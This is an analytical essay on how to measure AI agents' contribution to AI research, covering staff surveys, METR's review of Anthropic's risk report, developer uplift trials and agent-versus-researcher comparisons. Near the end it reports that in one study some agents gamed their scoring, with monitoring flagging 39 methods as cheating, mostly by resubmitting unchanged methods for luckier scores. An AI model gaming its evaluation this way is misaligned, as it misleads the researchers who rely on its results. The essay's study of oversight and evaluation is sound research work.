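Token counts are a poor measure of how much agents influence decisions. An agent can recommend dropping a project in fifty tokens and then use a million to rewrite some code. The researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 similarly said that they formed hypotheses quickly and spent far longer implementing them, but that both were crucial. Planning would therefore use few tokens even if agents shaped many of OpenAI's choices. Researchers may also discuss plans with a model outside the coding tools that OpenAI logged.

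According to OpenAI, its staff still set the research agenda, pick out the promising ideas and findings, and make the final decision on expanding, halting or releasing a system. The token data fit that statement but can't confirm it. For a better test, an assessor could take a random sample of projects that OpenAI started, expanded or cancelled, and find where the idea for each decision first appeared in the records. If agents proposed many of the cancellations and managers nearly always agreed, it would be formally correct to say that people decide, but misleading about who was directing the research.

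People also set the goals for OpenAI's September milestone, an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Defining a task well can be a large part of the work, so an assessor should record how long the researcher spent defining it and how many times they rewrote the request.

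OpenAI had an AI classifier examine agents' sessions to find out how often they succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are estimates of human time. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described them as the time agents took, which may have been much shorter.

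The intervention figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't give the share of all tasks that agents finish alone. If 100 tasks produced 50 successes and people intervened in 30 of those, agents would have completed 20 of the 100 without help. Interventions also range from typing "continue" to pointing out that the experiment tests the wrong hypothesis. An assessor should classify each one by whether it gave permission to proceed, corrected a fact, or introduced a new method or goal.

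OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for a chart, but it could change the success rate substantially. Suppose 40 out of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 67 percent, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Sessions on real research questions may also be excluded most often, since a new training method is harder to judge than a crashed script.

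In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, a less favorable reading than the company's own. A change in the mix of tasks could make either reading wrong. As agents improve, researchers give them harder problems, so a six-hour task from July may be harder than one from January. An assessor could settle the matter by running the January and July models on the same tasks and having people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

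Anthropic reports a much higher success rate. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Claude was the judge here too, and it counted a session as successful only if the agent clearly achieved the user's aims without needing corrections. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI includes successes in which people stepped in and the tasks differ. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can move its figures in the short term.

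Assessors should record safety interventions separately from researchers' redirections of agents. In August, an automated monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, and a separate system passed about 50 cases a week to people. Those numbers cover dangerous or suspicious actions, so a researcher could redirect an agent twenty times in an afternoon without the monitor blocking anything.

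### Anthropic's test of the next research step

Few published studies directly test research judgement. In one, Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it identified a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the answer. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

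Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64 percent of the time, a difference of about 17 moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, and it says the result isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20 percent of the time.

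The combined result depends on how often researchers take detours. Suppose every moment in a research session belongs to one of the two groups, and the 20 percent figure applies to Mythos Preview. If researchers took a detour at one moment in ten, the judge would prefer the model's choice about 24 percent of the time overall. That figure would pass 50 percent only if detours made up more than two thirds of all moments. A model could be useful even at a rate well below 50 percent if researchers could recognise its good suggestions and ignore the rest.

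The judge also had more evidence about the researcher's choice than about the model's. It could see what happened after the researcher's decision, including every problem that came up, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed for reasons that only a trial would reveal. The 20 percent result suggests that the judge did not automatically favour models, but it doesn't remove this imbalance. An assessor could copy the state of a project at randomly chosen moments, carry out both choices with equal time and compute, and have human experts compare the results.

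The researchers were already working with Claude when they took the detours. If Claude suggested some of them earlier in the session, the test partly compares a newer model with an older one. The full transcripts would show how often that happened. The test also begins after someone has chosen the problem, so it can't measure whether a model would have picked one worth investigating.

### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

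A dispute in biology raises the same question of who deserves credit. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

Either account could be true. Claude might have added an important step to the group's work or restated something the group already knew. To tell which, an assessor would need the group's dated notes, everything the group entered into Claude, and the prompts and outputs behind Anthropic's claim. The assessor could then list what people knew before and after Claude contributed.

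The same thing could easily happen inside a developer, where agents may have access to internal documents and chat messages. An agent could find an employee's half-finished idea in an old document and propose it as the next experiment. An assessor who saw only the agent's output would credit the agent with the idea. The assessor should therefore obtain a list of everything the agent read. The assessor could also run the same model several times without the document. If the model never proposed the experiment in those runs, the employee probably deserves much of the credit.

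### A procedure for assigning credit

An assessor could combine these checks in one procedure, which would produce an estimate that doesn't depend on the developer's own model.

1. Draw a random sample of projects. The assessor should compile the full list from computing jobs, staff assignments and budgets, and include abandoned work. If the developer nominates the projects, the sample will probably contain too many of its successes. Large projects deserve a higher chance of selection, and the assessor can correct for this when calculating averages.

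2. Collect the full record of each project: prompts, agent outputs, documents that agents read, code reviews, meeting notes, and decisions to start, redirect or stop the work. Interviews can fill gaps where staff made decisions in person, but the assessor should mark those answers as recollections.

3. Divide each project into decisions and assign each one to a phase on Epoch's list. Then identify who proposed the decision, who changed it and who approved it. This separates an agent that chose an experiment from one that carried out somebody else's plan.

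4. Give the records to at least two experienced human raters who work independently and have no stake in the result. Labels such as "Contributor A" and "Contributor B" can replace the names of people and models. Raters judge how much each contributor mattered before they learn which one was the AI system. Writing style will sometimes give it away, so the assessor should ask raters to guess and report how often they were right.

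5. Report how far the raters agreed, along with the ratings themselves.

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. Suppose two raters each credit AI with 70 percent of decisions and people with the other 30 percent, and they agree on 80 percent of cases. If they had assigned credit at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

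κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted κ is better for the six automation levels, because confusing AL3 with AL4 is a smaller error than confusing AL0 with AL5.

Human rating is slow, so the assessor has to decide how many tasks are enough. With 400 independently chosen tasks, a result of 26 percent at AL4 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Tasks from the same project tend to resemble one another, which makes the real margin wider. An AI rater could rate thousands more tasks, provided the assessor first compares its ratings with the human ones and publishes the differences.

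Some cases will remain in dispute because an idea grew out of a long exchange between a researcher and an agent, so raters should be able to record shared credit. If they attribute 20 percent of the Decide phase to AI, 70 percent to people and 10 percent to both, the assessor can report AI's share as 20 to 30 percent.

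## Staff surveys and METR's review of one

Rating past projects takes time, and a developer has to decide within weeks whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has therefore asked its staff how much more they get done with a model's help, and whether the model could replace a junior colleague. The second question comes from the AI R&D-4 threshold in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

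Anthropic used to rely more on automated tests, which could show that a model was below the threshold as long as it scored badly. By February 2026 the tests could no longer show this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of them. In one test it made a kernel run 427 times faster, past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. It also scored 0.613 on a set of small research tasks, above the limit of 0.6, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's February assessment of catastrophic risks.

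Those tasks had clear goals and automatic scoring, which a junior researcher's work often lacks. Anthropic argued that measuring a model's effects on real work could be cheaper and more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, but conceded that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi responded "Yikes" to this use of an employee survey, though he thought other developers' systems were worse.

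### The sixteen answers

Anthropic asked whether improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that runs it as an agent) could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. But people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

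Eleven of the 16 initially said replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of those five contradicted themselves, for example by also saying the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

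The same staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent (twice the output). In a sample this small, a single answer can move the mean. If all 16 people gave an estimate and only one said 700 percent, the mean without that person would be about 115 percent.

### METR's objections

Anthropic used the survey in its February Risk Report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that argument between March and May, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and summaries of the five follow-up conversations. METR published the original and updated versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk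 Report* (2026) on 8 May. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and rated none of them critical.

| METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every probability below 50 percent | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of AI's effect on their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up progress before it automates all research | Significant |
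| Anthropic assumed, without an argument, that AI research gives early warning for other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant (original review only) |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording favoured low-risk answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
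| Anthropic omitted a word that limited the question | Minor (original review only) |

The lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. It covered both a 45 percent chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance. All 16 could have thought there was a 40 percent chance of a replacement within three months, which is not very low, and the published result would have been the same.

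For the same reason, the sample size matters less than it seems to. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample and had all immediately answered "unlikely", up to about 17 percent of staff could have disagreed (a one-sided 95 percent limit). A survey of 1,000 people would have made that range much narrower, but it still couldn't have distinguished a 1 percent risk from a 49 percent one.

METR bases its objection about judgement on its own trials with software developers, whose beliefs about their speed differed from what METR measured. The replacement question is even harder to answer because it asks people to predict how well a model would work with tools that don't exist yet. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from staff who had spent little time with the model. The Risk Report adds that some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

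The survey's wording may have biased the answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter set of safeguards under consideration, and its opening line described staff's answers as a main input to the decision on whether to apply them. The table with the replacement question described the capabilities of a junior researcher that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that the title and opening line made staff somewhat more likely to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The table's label might also have led staff to understate what the model could do.

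Anthropic had a good reason to contact people who had contradicted themselves, but it contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. One of the other 11 might have had a harder threshold in mind and changed "unlikely" to "likely" after a similar conversation. METR also noted that an employee may feel more pressure in a direct conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in these cases, though it had only Anthropic's summaries.

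METR's broadest objection concerns the survey's purpose. Asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher cannot measure research acceleration, and a "no" does not rule out a large acceleration. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, yet progress could be far faster than before. In a milder example from the survey, the median respondent reported that a model had doubled their output, though by Anthropic's count nobody thought it could replace a junior researcher.

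METR thought Anthropic was probably right to use AI research as an early indicator for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but it still wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI's performance with that of human experts in several fields.

### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report didn't establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Information that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, made the risk look lower. METR still thought it needed outside evidence, which included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

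Much of that evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. METR's agreement in May therefore supports the conclusion much more than the method. That agreement also applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so it doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview.

For some models, an assessor will never have evidence from public use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. If a developer uses such a model only for its own research, outsiders can't learn from months of customer reports, so a poor survey leaves a larger gap in the evidence. The article, which covers Anthropic's August risk report, also says the company now sees signs of acceleration in its models' ability to carry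 out automated research.

### The original and updated reviews

The two versions of METR's review reach the same conclusion. METR updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and dropped two objections.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the replacement question and "was clearly answering something different". One of METR's objections was that the count of 0 out of 16 inaccurately included this person among those who had rejected the threshold. A better summary would have been that one person gave no direct answer and the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent.

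The other concerned the word "modest", which Anthropic had used to describe scaffolding improvements in its question to staff but left out of its report. Without it, readers could have concluded that staff had ruled out a replacement even after major improvements, which would be a stronger claim.

METR recommends the original version to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. METR promised another review if the revised report changed its opinion. A later copy of METR's summary page still describes the revision as expected and lists no further review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August report but had not done so.

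METR had also recommended indicators that don't depend on staff opinion, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research. In June 2026, Anthropic reached its finding on automated research for a newer model by comparing the model with the company's human engineers and by considering the trend in capabilities and METR's external tests.

### The poll of 130 researchers

In March 2026, while METR's review was under way, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives the median answer as "around 4x as much output with Mythos Preview", compared with having no AI models. The comparison covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

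That last condition is useful because it excludes work that staff took on only because AI made it easy. The poll also has a clear baseline of no AI at all, so it doesn't give the gain over the previous model. But "output" could mean lines of code, finished experiments or useful results, and the poll measured none of them directly.

Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be "somewhat lower" than fourfold. It thought many respondents might not have considered possible biases or the details of the definition, and it cited METR's research on overestimates. It still found the overall claim plausible. Redwood Research had asked in April to what extent a fourfold gain was the company's own view rather than a summary of what staff believed. Anthropic's later wording suggests that it endorses a large gain but not the exact figure.

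The rise from a median of 2x for Opus 4.6 to 4x for Mythos Preview doesn't show that the newer model doubled anyone's productivity. Anthropic had deliberately included maintenance staff among the 16, while the 130 came from research teams. The questions may also have differed. To measure the change, an assessor would need to ask the same question of the same people, or of two random samples.

A typical individual speed-up can also differ from the speed-up for a team. Suppose a project has two steps, done one after the other by different people, and each takes ten days without AI. One person works eight times faster with AI and the other 1.3 times faster. Their average speed-up is 4.65x, but the project takes about nine days instead of 20, a speed-up of 2.2x.

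Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also covers an extended staff survey about Mythos Preview, with more detailed questions. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents didn't expect the model to become a full replacement for a junior researcher. They were almost evenly divided on ambiguous week-long tasks and more optimistic about those with a clear scope. Separate questions like these are more useful to an assessor than a single question about replacement because they show which kinds of work still depend on people.

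### A survey that an assessor could use

METR recommended either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample, neutral wording and a better description of each person's access to the model. An assessor could go further and ask about events that people can later check:

- "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that by 1 June this model will complete at least eight of the ten tasks below without human help?" The assessor would choose the tasks from recent work by junior researchers and describe the tools that the model may use.
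- "How many hours did you spend on your last finished task, including time spent instructing and checking AI? How many would you have needed with the previous model, and with no AI?" Hours avoid the confusion between a 200 percent gain and a doubling.

The assessor could then score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 40 percent scores 0.16 and a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001. If it does happen, the 1 percent forecast scores 0.98. One forecast is little evidence of anyone's judgement, so each person should forecast the outcomes of many separate tasks.

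The assessor should invite all research staff or a random sample from the staff list. If about 30 percent of staff expect a replacement, a random sample of 16 has a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. The margin falls to about nine points with 100 people and to between four and five with 400. These margins hold only if everyone replies, so the assessor should also find out whether heavy AI users were more likely to respond.

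Usage logs are more reliable than memory for establishing how many hours each person has spent with the model and which version they used. The assessor could then compare the answers of heavy and light users. A difference between them may reflect either knowledge of the model or the kind of work they do. To test for framing effects, the assessor could precede the replacement question by asking a random half of staff what the model can do and the other half what it can't do. If the two halves give different probabilities, the wording has influenced the answers.

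Staff should send their replies directly to the assessor, under codes that match the usage logs but hide their names from the developer. The assessor should conduct any follow-up interviews, choose interviewees at random from every answer group, and keep both the first and the revised answers. The developer would receive only totals. This would protect someone whose answer might delay a launch and prevent a missing reply from being counted as a "no".

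The assessor should repeat the survey every few months and for each major model, with some of the same people and some new ones. Returning respondents would show how opinions change, and the new ones would show whether taking part had affected the others' answers. The core questions should stay the same. If the developer finds better ones, it can add them at the end.

Finally, the assessor should check a random sample of estimated hours against measured times on comparable tasks. If staff report a fourfold gain on tasks where the measured gain is 2.5-fold, the assessor has reason to reduce staff estimates for similar tasks by about the same proportion. This correction may not hold for month-long projects, where staff have fewer past examples to compare with and measured times are much harder to obtain.

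## Trials and comparisons with matched human researchers

Measured times come from two kinds of study. A randomised trial measures uplift by randomly deciding whether a person may use AI on each task, then comparing the times with and without it. A head-to-head comparison tests whether an agent could do the work alone by having people and agents attempt the same problem separately. The results can differ because an agent that fails alone may still save a researcher half a day. The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* argues that there is very little good data on teams of people and AI.

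Trials need to randomly assign which tasks allow AI because people don't choose tasks for AI at random. If an engineer gives agents the simple bugs and keeps the hard ones, the tasks done with AI will take less time even if the agents save no time. Random assignment prevents this bias, provided she describes each task before learning whether she may use AI for it. Otherwise she could make the task larger or smaller in response.

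### What makes a human baseline matched

A baseline is matched if comparable people do the same task under the same conditions as the AI system. Eight conditions matter most in AI research.

| Condition | What goes wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Skill | Beating a student is weak evidence that an agent could replace a senior researcher |
| Familiarity with the code | A newcomer spends hours reading files that a regular contributor already knows |
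| Time | Short limits favour agents, which read instructions and start work within minutes |
| Information | A side that learns its score after each attempt can correct its mistakes |
| Tools | A person without their usual software works below their normal speed |
| Compute | Extra chips allow more experiments, whoever designs them |
| Incentives | A person on a flat hourly rate has little reason to hurry |
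| Scoring | An automatic test may pass work that a colleague would send back |

The baseline also depends on how researchers treat people who give up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises the human times behind METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Participants could drop tasks when they made no progress, most had to stop at 8 hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts. Suppose two of five people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and the other three give up on work that would have taken them 12 hours each. The successful attempts average 5 hours, but the average for all five people would have been 9.2 hours.

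### METR's trial of early 2025

Early trials of AI coding tools often used a single invented exercise. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, by having programmers write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that Copilot users were 56 percent faster. They point out that the exercise was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

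For METR, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already knew. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features, split into tasks of about two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and asked them to record their screens.

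When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their hours both before and after a colleague reviewed the work, so the totals included the corrections that reviewers asked for. The result was the percentage change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

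Across 246 tasks, AI increased completion times by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. For a task that took ten hours without AI, they thought they had needed eight hours with it, when they had needed about twelve. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so they understood their own work but misjudged AI's effect on it. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

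Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, but spent time prompting, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of the code and the size of the projects. Staff at a frontier AI developer also know their code well, but much of their experimental code is new, and the same tools might have helped with that code.

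The 19 percent figure is out of date because it describes tools from February to June 2025. The gap between the effect participants believed AI had and the measured effect is still the main reason to doubt staff surveys, though nobody has measured whether the gap is as large with current agents.

Even this trial didn't cover all of the participants' work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also excluded large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to describe in advance, though AI might have helped more with those.

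### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025. When METR's *Progress Report* (2025) appeared that autumn, about 40 developers had completed around 300 tasks, already more than in the first trial. METR also helped run a "man vs machine" hackathon, where more than 100 coders produced data on software built from scratch.

The final data covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times for these ten by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero effect. The central estimates are equivalent to speed-ups of about 1.22x and 1.04x.

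METR thinks these numbers are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

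A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 70 ordinary tasks, which take 4 hours each without AI and 3.5 hours with it, and 30 others, which average 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If he submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial finds a 12.5 percent cut in time. Across all 100 tasks, AI would cut the total from 880 hours to 305, or by about 65 percent.

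METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. The change makes the two trials harder to compare, even for the ten developers who did both. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others said the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI.

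Timekeeping also became harder because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a developer starts three agents at once, each on a separate task, and all three finish after three hours. If the developer records three hours for each task, the total is nine hours, although only three have passed. If each task would also have taken three hours by hand, the trial would show no speed-up when the true speed-up was threefold.

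*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* looks for signs of the missing gains in the data METR collected. The overall speed-up was 6 percent, but estimates for different tasks and developers ranged from 5 to 25 percent. Combining assumptions that deliberately favoured high values gave about 20 percent. This estimate uses only tasks that people submitted, so the speed-up on tasks they kept back could be much larger.

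In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the organisation called its trial method "now unreliable". It is considering six other approaches:

- shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay
- observation of how developers already use AI
- better questionnaires combined with records of time use
- fixed tasks set by the researchers
- tests of agents working alone
- assigning whole people, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI

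Using fixed tasks prevents participants from holding back work they would hate to do without AI, but the researchers running the trial may choose unrepresentative tasks. Assigning people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI stops participants from reserving their best tasks for AI, but makes enthusiasts more likely to refuse to join. METR's *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research list, has entries up to late August 2026 and shows no newer trial of developers.

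METR tried the observational approach on its own staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). An AI judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven people and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time staff actually spent, the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

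### Which tasks the trial should use

Some participants in the follow-up had begun to choose different work because agents were good at it. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how much this can affect a result. In its example, an engineer values documents and code changes equally and needs a balance of the two. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour.

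In an eight-hour day without AI, the engineer spends four hours on each kind of work and completes four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, the same division of time gives four documents and four code changes. The uplift then depends on the list of tasks:

- The old list would take 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it, so uplift on old tasks is 1.67x.
- The new list would take 24 hours without AI and 8 with it, so uplift on new tasks is 3x.
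- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises 2.24-fold.

METR shows that, under simple assumptions, the gain in value from AI lies between the speedup on tasks chosen before agents existed and the speedup on current tasks. A trial could therefore draw half its tasks from a list that predates agents and half from current work, and report the two results as lower and upper bounds. These bounds are only approximate, because they assume that people know how much AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, and the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how much it helped them.

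### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic compares Claude with people on a task that avoids many of these problems, the test of speeding up training code. It gives every new model the same starting code, and the faster version must still pass a set of correctness checks. Its models' average speed-up rose from about 3x to about 52x within a year. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

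Anthropic calls this comparison like-for-like. Both sides had the same task, but Anthropic doesn't report how many people attempted it, how they were chosen or how well they knew the code. It also doesn't report what chips and tools each side had, how long Claude ran or how many attempts went into each average. The phrase "would need" could describe a measured result or an informed guess.

The numbers also measure different things. The human figure is the time needed to reach a fixed mark, while Claude's is the level it reached. Dividing 52 by 4 doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better than a researcher, because nobody has reported what a researcher would achieve with more time.

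How long a person would need to match Claude's 52x speed-up depends on how much harder each further gain is. A 4x speed-up means halving the running time twice, and 52x means halving it about 5.7 times. If every halving took equally long, someone who reached 4x in four to eight hours would reach 52x in 11 to 23 hours. If each halving took twice as long as the one before, they would need 68 to 136 hours. Claude's result could therefore equal a few days of human work or several weeks, and a person might also get stuck well short of 52x.

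Speed-up multiples from different tasks are also hard to compare. In the kernel test for Claude Opus 4.6, a 300-fold speed-up counted as only 40 hours of expert work.

For a better comparison, an assessor could recruit perhaps ten researchers with known experience, give them the same machine as Claude, and record their best result after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 40 hours. The same chart should show Claude's results, with its running time and compute. There is a precedent for using human attempts in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research engineering tasks for which METR collected 71 attempts from experts. Some of the ten researchers should work with an older Claude model, since few researchers now optimise code without AI help.

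### Agents against researchers' ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a larger comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to find training methods that reduce each of ten bad model behaviors, such as deceiving or flattering users. Chen and Kirchner list Anthropic as an affiliation, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

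For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and received a score. They could read each other's results and build on each other's code. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

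If the original model scores 0.4 and the trained one scores 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

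The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. That average includes failures where every human idea scored zero or the best one damaged the model's general abilities. On the four failures where an acceptable human idea scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The agents saw a score after each attempt and could abandon whatever failed, while the researchers never learned whether their methods needed a small correction.

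Random variation also favoured the agents, because their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and scores vary from one training run to the next. If all 150 methods were equally good and the variation had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value. The researchers supplied only about four ideas per failure, so chance could inflate their best score much less. Some agents tried to exploit the variation. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

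Some of the gain was certainly real, because the agents' leading methods for all ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It is still uncertain how far ahead of the researchers the agents would be under equal conditions. To find out, an assessor could give both sides the same number of attempts and the same feedback, then rerun each side's leading method on a new test.

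Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 where the agents chose their own direction. Both sets performed about equally well, which suggests that for problems with good benchmarks, an experienced researcher's idea adds little to the agents' search. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read the same human-written literature.

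According to the paper, an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. The chips that trained the models are a separate expense. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on problems that have no score to optimize. It uses a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's original authors judge its answer. The agent can't look up the solution, and the judges have spent months on the same question.

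The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how far researchers can identify and control a language model's persona. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with six days, $3,000 for model use, extra credit for chips and full internet access.

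Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. The literature reviews impressed the judges, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too early and presented weak negative results as important findings.

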